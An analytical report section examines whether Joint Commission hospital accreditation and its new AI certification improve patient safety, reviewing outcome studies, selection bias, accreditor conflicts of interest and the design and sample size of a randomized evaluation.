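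That would happen most directly if the Joint Commission added its AI requirements to general accreditation. Lawyers at Polsinelli expected this before the certification existed. In National Law Review's *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance* (2025), they wrote that the guidance signals the likely approach to future surveys, and that surveyors "may soon request evidence" of AI governance.

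The Joint Commission's public statements describe the programme as a voluntary certification and do not announce such a move, but some of its language suggests wider ambitions. When it announced its partnership with CHAI, it spoke of spreading good AI practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organizations and programmes. At the launch, its chief executive, Jonathan Perlin, referred to a "fast-growing need for universal standards". With one known holder, the certification is far from universal, whereas accreditation already reaches thousands of hospitals.

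The Joint Commission also has reasons not to add AI requirements to its hospital accreditation. It cut 714 requirements from the programme at the start of 2026, after years of complaints about the burden, and a new chapter on AI would add to that burden. Hospitals that objected could move to one of the other approved accreditors. The health department would probably object too. It approves the Joint Commission's accreditation for Medicare, so including AI rules based partly on CHAI's work would look much more like the government-backed private regulation that O'Neill and Makary said they would not allow.

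A smaller step that needs no new standard seems more likely. Surveyors could ask about AI under the existing general requirements on quality and safety, for example by including a sepsis alert when they trace the care of a patient who had sepsis. A hospital accredited by the Joint Commission should be ready for such questions even if it never applies for the certificate. It should also read any field review notice that mentions AI, since a proposed requirement would normally appear there first.

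## Whether accreditation and certification make care safer

No published study appears to have measured whether the certification makes patients safer. Such a study is unlikely so soon, because the only known holder announced its certificate in late July 2026. Four months of records from one hospital network would not be enough to separate the effect of the review from the effects of other changes there. The nearest evidence comes from research on general hospital accreditation.

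### Accredited hospitals and state-inspected hospitals

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by The Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. It used surveys of discharged patients and data on 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The comparison of deaths and readmissions adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, teaching status, ownership and location.

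| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% | −0.4 points (−0.8 to −0.1) |
| Death within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3) |
| Readmission within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | −0.8 points (−1.3 to −0.4) |
| Readmission within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.6) |
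| Patients' star rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 | −0.2 (−0.3 to −0.1) |

Only the difference in medical readmissions clearly favoured accredited hospitals. Lam and colleagues made four main comparisons, so they required a P value below 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. The difference in medical deaths had a P value of 0.03, which did not meet that threshold, and they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion is a little strong, because most researchers would have called the difference in medical deaths significant if it had been the only result tested, though it was small.

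Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations. Death rates among medical patients were 10.1% and 10.3% respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain, and readmission rates were nearly identical. The one exception was in a secondary analysis of hospitals accredited in 2014, where those accredited by the Joint Commission had fewer surgical deaths the following year.

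Joint Commission executives objected that the study compared "two radically different groups of hospitals", according to Porter's *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals tend to treat sicker patients, and billing records don't show how ill someone was on arrival. The surgical comparison was especially weak because more than 80% of operations at the state-inspected hospitals were hip replacements.

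These are fair criticisms, but the executives then used the same data to claim that patients at Joint Commission hospitals had 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. Those figures are 0.4% and 0.8% of 3 million admissions. If the two groups are too different to compare, the difference between them cannot show that accreditation saved anyone. Even if the comparison were valid, the confidence interval would range from 3,000 to 24,000 fewer deaths.

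Both groups of hospitals in the study underwent inspections, so it compared two kinds of inspector and could not show what happens without inspection. A hospital that forgoes the AI certification may have no outside review of its AI, so the weak results for accreditation don't prove that an AI review would achieve nothing.

### What happens while surveyors are in the building

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, compared each hospital with itself to avoid the problem of comparing different hospitals. Using Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, they compared patients admitted during the week of a Joint Commission survey with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Because the surveys were unannounced, the two groups should have been similar, and their recorded characteristics were.

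Of 244,787 patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of about 1.46 million patients admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower in survey weeks (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers reshuffled the survey dates 1,000 times. The actual reduction was larger than 99.5% of those produced by the reshuffled dates. At major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

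The fall was temporary, and nobody knows what caused it. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the infections, cardiac arrest deaths or other safety measures they examined. Staff may have been more careful. Some hospitals may also have guessed the survey date. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that facilities have told Medicare's administrators they know when to expect surveyors. If those hospitals became more careful a week early, the study would have underestimated the effect.

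This is probably the best evidence that outside review can save lives, but it is discouraging because the benefit did not last. An AI review offers even less of this benefit. It probably takes one day, after 30 days' notice, and a nurse who is extra careful about sepsis alerts that day will help only the patients on her ward.

### What the wider research adds

Reviews of the research have not settled whether accreditation makes care safer. *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (Pellegrini, 2019) cites the Joint Commission's own count of 170 statistical studies of accreditation and certification, which classed 135 as positive, 22 as neutral, nine as mixed and four as negative. Two independent reviews reached more cautious conclusions. *Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023) examined 33 earlier reviews and described the evidence of effect as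 contested, and *Impact of hospital accreditation on quality improvement in healthcare* (Alhawajreh, Paterson and Jackson, 2023) found inconsistent results.

Many studies of accreditation measure whether hospitals follow the procedures that accreditors ask for, so counting positive studies can mislead. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) counted studies of patients' clinical outcomes separately. Of these 24 studies, 15 reported a positive effect, five did not, and none found overall harm. But the favourable comparisons of mortality came from only two accreditation schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's.

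In several studies, hospitals that complied closely with the standards had fewer deaths than hospitals that complied poorly. This suggests that surveyors can tell well-run hospitals from badly run ones, but it does not show that the surveys made any hospital better.

A stronger design follows hospitals over time and compares them with others that did not become accredited. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used this design and found no significant overall improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. One measure of bloodstream infection improved, but hospital deaths appeared to rise. The researchers wondered whether accredited hospitals had begun to receive sicker patients, but that does less to explain why deaths from heart attacks also rose.

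In a before-and-after study without a comparison group, changes that were happening everywhere can look like effects of accreditation. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety* (Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues, 2025) is a review that excluded articles that included non-accredited hospitals, so it cannot easily rule this out.

Stroke care certification is a closer parallel to the AI certification than whole-hospital accreditation is, because it also covers one activity. The Joint Commission's count combines accreditation and certification, so it doesn't show whether narrower reviews do better. Studies of general accreditation that looked at single conditions have had mixed results. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals*, a South Korean study, reports lower mortality among heart attack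 patients where accreditation was stronger but no difference in readmissions, similar to the results of a Danish study. Lam and colleagues cite another study in which accreditation brought no larger improvement for patients with acute stroke, heart failure or ulcers.

Even good results for stroke certification would apply only partly to AI certification. Stroke has a clear diagnosis and a treatment whose timing staff already record, so the results of stroke care are much easier to measure than those of a hospital's whole range of AI tools.

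### Better hospitals may seek certificates

Hospitals choose whether to apply for certification, and those that choose to may already be better run. This selection effect can make a worthless certificate look valuable. Suppose there are 100 hospitals with equal numbers of sepsis patients. Half are well run and miss 20% of cases, while the rest miss 40%. Thirty of the well-run hospitals and five of the others get certified, and the review changes nothing at any of them:

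| | Well run | Less well run | Average share of cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 30 | 5 | 23% |
| Not certified | 20 | 45 | 34% |

The share of cases missed is 11 percentage points lower at the certified hospitals, although certification has had no effect. Hackensack Meridian Health fits this pattern, since it had run its AI governance framework for four years before it was certified.

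Selection matters less to a patient who only wants to find a good hospital. In the example, a certified hospital is a safer choice, whatever the reason. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for a review, or a health plan deciding whether to require one, needs to know whether the review itself improves care.

Selection could bias the accreditation research in either direction. Lam and colleagues expected richer hospitals to seek accreditation, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is. Pellegrini argues that accredited hospitals look worse than they are because they treat sicker patients. Both are plausible, and Medicare billing records can't show which effect is larger.

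### What carries over to AI

The warning about selection applies to the AI certification, as does the finding that improvement can disappear once surveyors leave. Lam and colleagues also suggest that accreditation may do little for outcomes because it concentrates on structures and processes. Better processes only sometimes lead to better outcomes. The AI certification checks processes too, so it has the same weakness.

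AI makes the effect of certification even harder to measure because tools keep changing between reviews, through updates and drift. Researchers would have to record which version each hospital was using, or they might attribute a vendor's improvement to certification.

Harm from an AI tool is also hard to trace back to the tool. Suppose a sepsis alert fails to go off and the patient dies. The doctor might have missed the signs anyway, or the patient might have died despite prompt treatment. When a note-drafting tool leaves out a drug allergy, the harm may come months later at another hospital.

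Total deaths are therefore a poor measure of AI governance. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, and better governance leads a hospital to fix its alert so that it catches 16 of those cases instead of 12. If the earlier warning saves one in 20 of the extra patients caught, the fix would prevent 0.2 deaths per 1,000 patients, lowering the death rate by 0.02 percentage points. That benefit would be well worth having, but even a study the size of Lam's could not detect it.

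Pellegrini makes a stronger case for accreditation here, arguing that it won't improve every aspect of quality and that researchers should measure the outcomes it is designed to improve. He also credits surveyors with helping hospitals move toward high reliability, which means doing dangerous work with very few failures. On this view, safety requires dependable processes. That seems right for AI, since a hospital can't notice that an AI tool has stopped working if it doesn't know it has the tool.

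Monitoring alone is not enough to make care safer. A hospital can review its missed sepsis cases every month, record that its sepsis alert is getting worse, and leave it on. Researchers studying the effects of certification also have to avoid outcomes that the standards themselves require. If they measure success by whether a hospital has an AI policy, certified hospitals will succeed by definition. The share of sepsis cases missed and the number of serious errors in visit notes are better measures, because a hospital can't improve them with paperwork alone.

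Existing research on hospital AI provides some of the data such a study needs. The federal survey of predictive AI shows which hospitals test their models, and the four-system study of Epic's sepsis alert shows how much the alert's accuracy varies from place to place. To link governance to harm, researchers would have to collect both kinds of data, as well as patient outcomes, from the same hospitals.

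### Who pays the reviewer

Hospitals pay the accreditors that judge them. In comments to Medicare's administrators, critics said this gives accreditors a financial interest in keeping clients accredited and not driving them to a competitor. They also said an accreditor that sells consulting could play down faults to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), the new federal rule on accreditors, sets out these objections and adds that accreditors' board members are often senior managers at hospitals the accreditor reviews.

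CMS also has figures on what accreditors miss, because state inspectors used to recheck a sample of accredited facilities. In 42% of hospital checks and 46% of critical access hospital checks in the 2019 fiscal year, they found at least one serious fault that the accreditor had not cited. A fault counted as serious if it substantially limited the facility's ability to give adequate care or harmed patients' health or safety.

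The 42% is the share of checked surveys in which the accreditor appeared to miss at least one fault, not the share of faults missed. Some of those faults may have arisen between the two visits. The figure is an average for all accreditors, with no separate result for the Joint Commission, and it is old, because CMS suspended these checks during the pandemic and has not resumed them.

The figure also doesn't prove that fees are to blame, because accreditors of home health agencies charge fees too, and their rate was only 8%. Hospitals are far more complicated to inspect, which probably explains part of the gap. Whatever the cause, accreditors did a poor job if they missed something serious in two out of five hospital checks.

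The Joint Commission's reply mostly concerns consulting. Responding to a CMS request for information, it said that it and its affiliates, including the consulting arm Joint Commission Resources, are nonprofits with separate boards, according to PSQH's *TJC, Others Respond to CMS Concerns About AO Consulting, Conflicts of Interest*. Under a decades-old firewall, its surveyors and the affiliate's consultants may not discuss clients with each other. CMS said such firewalls may not be enough. Its new rule bars paid consulting before a facility's first survey, in the last 12 months of a three-year accreditation period, and in response to a complaint.

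A firewall does not remove the incentive to be lenient that comes from charging for the review itself. That incentive could be stronger for a voluntary certificate than for accreditation, since a hospital that expects to fail can choose not to apply, and the Joint Commission then earns no fee. But a certificate that everyone gets is soon worth little, so the Joint Commission also has a commercial reason to be strict. It is hard for outsiders to judge which incentive is stronger while so little about the reviews is public.

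The federal rule is unlikely to help, because it covers accreditation programmes that CMS has approved for Medicare, and the AI certification isn't one. The Joint Commission could copy the useful part voluntarily by paying outside experts to recheck a random sample of certified hospitals and publishing how often they found serious problems that its own reviewer had missed.

### A study that could test the certification

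The fairest test would randomize when hospitals are reviewed. Hospitals that apply would agree to a random draw, with half reviewed straight away and half after 12 months. Because every hospital would have chosen to apply, the two groups should be equally keen and well run on average, which would remove most of the selection problem.

The main outcome could be the share of sepsis cases that the alert misses or flags only after staff have begun treatment. Clinicians who don't know which group a hospital is in would review a sample of records, including those of patients who died without a sepsis diagnosis. Where patients had agreed, they could also compare a sample of visit notes with the recordings and count the serious errors. Incident reports would be a bad outcome measure because a hospital that improves its AI governance will probably report more errors, which would make the certificate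 appear to cause harm.

Measurement should start before hospitals apply, because much of the improvement may come while they prepare. It should continue for two years after the review, to show whether any benefit fades as it did after the accreditation surveys. Once the waiting group has also been reviewed, there will be no unreviewed group for a fair comparison, so later results can show only a trend.

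The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases missed without and with certification. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 40% to 30%, the study needs about 353 cases in each group.

But patients at the same hospital share the same alert and staff, so each extra case from one hospital adds less information than a case from a new one. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ measures how similar cases at the same hospital are. With 100 cases per hospital and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95, and each group needs 21 hospitals. Detecting a smaller fall, from 40% to 35%, would take 88 hospitals in each group.

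By comparison, a study would need more than 25 million patients in each group to detect the earlier example's 0.02-percentage-point fall in deaths from a mortality of 7%. It would need even more after allowing for similarities among patients in the same hospital.

The biggest source of bias in the randomized study would be that hospitals in the waiting group, knowing a review was coming, might fix their alerts early. This would make certification look less effective than it is. Comparing both groups with similar hospitals that never applied would give some idea of the size of this bias.

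If hospitals refused to wait, researchers could follow certified and uncertified hospitals over time, as the Mexican study did, matching them on size, system membership, record supplier and earlier sepsis results. Selection would again be the main source of bias, because a hospital might apply just as new managers were improving everything else. Checking whether the two groups' results were already diverging before the first application would detect some of this bias, but not the effect of managers who arrived in the same month as the application.

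Only one organization is known to hold the certification, so even the smaller randomized study is some way off. The Joint Commission could prepare for it now by asking each applicant to record its missed sepsis cases for the 12 months before the review, since hospitals may find those figures hard to reconstruct later.
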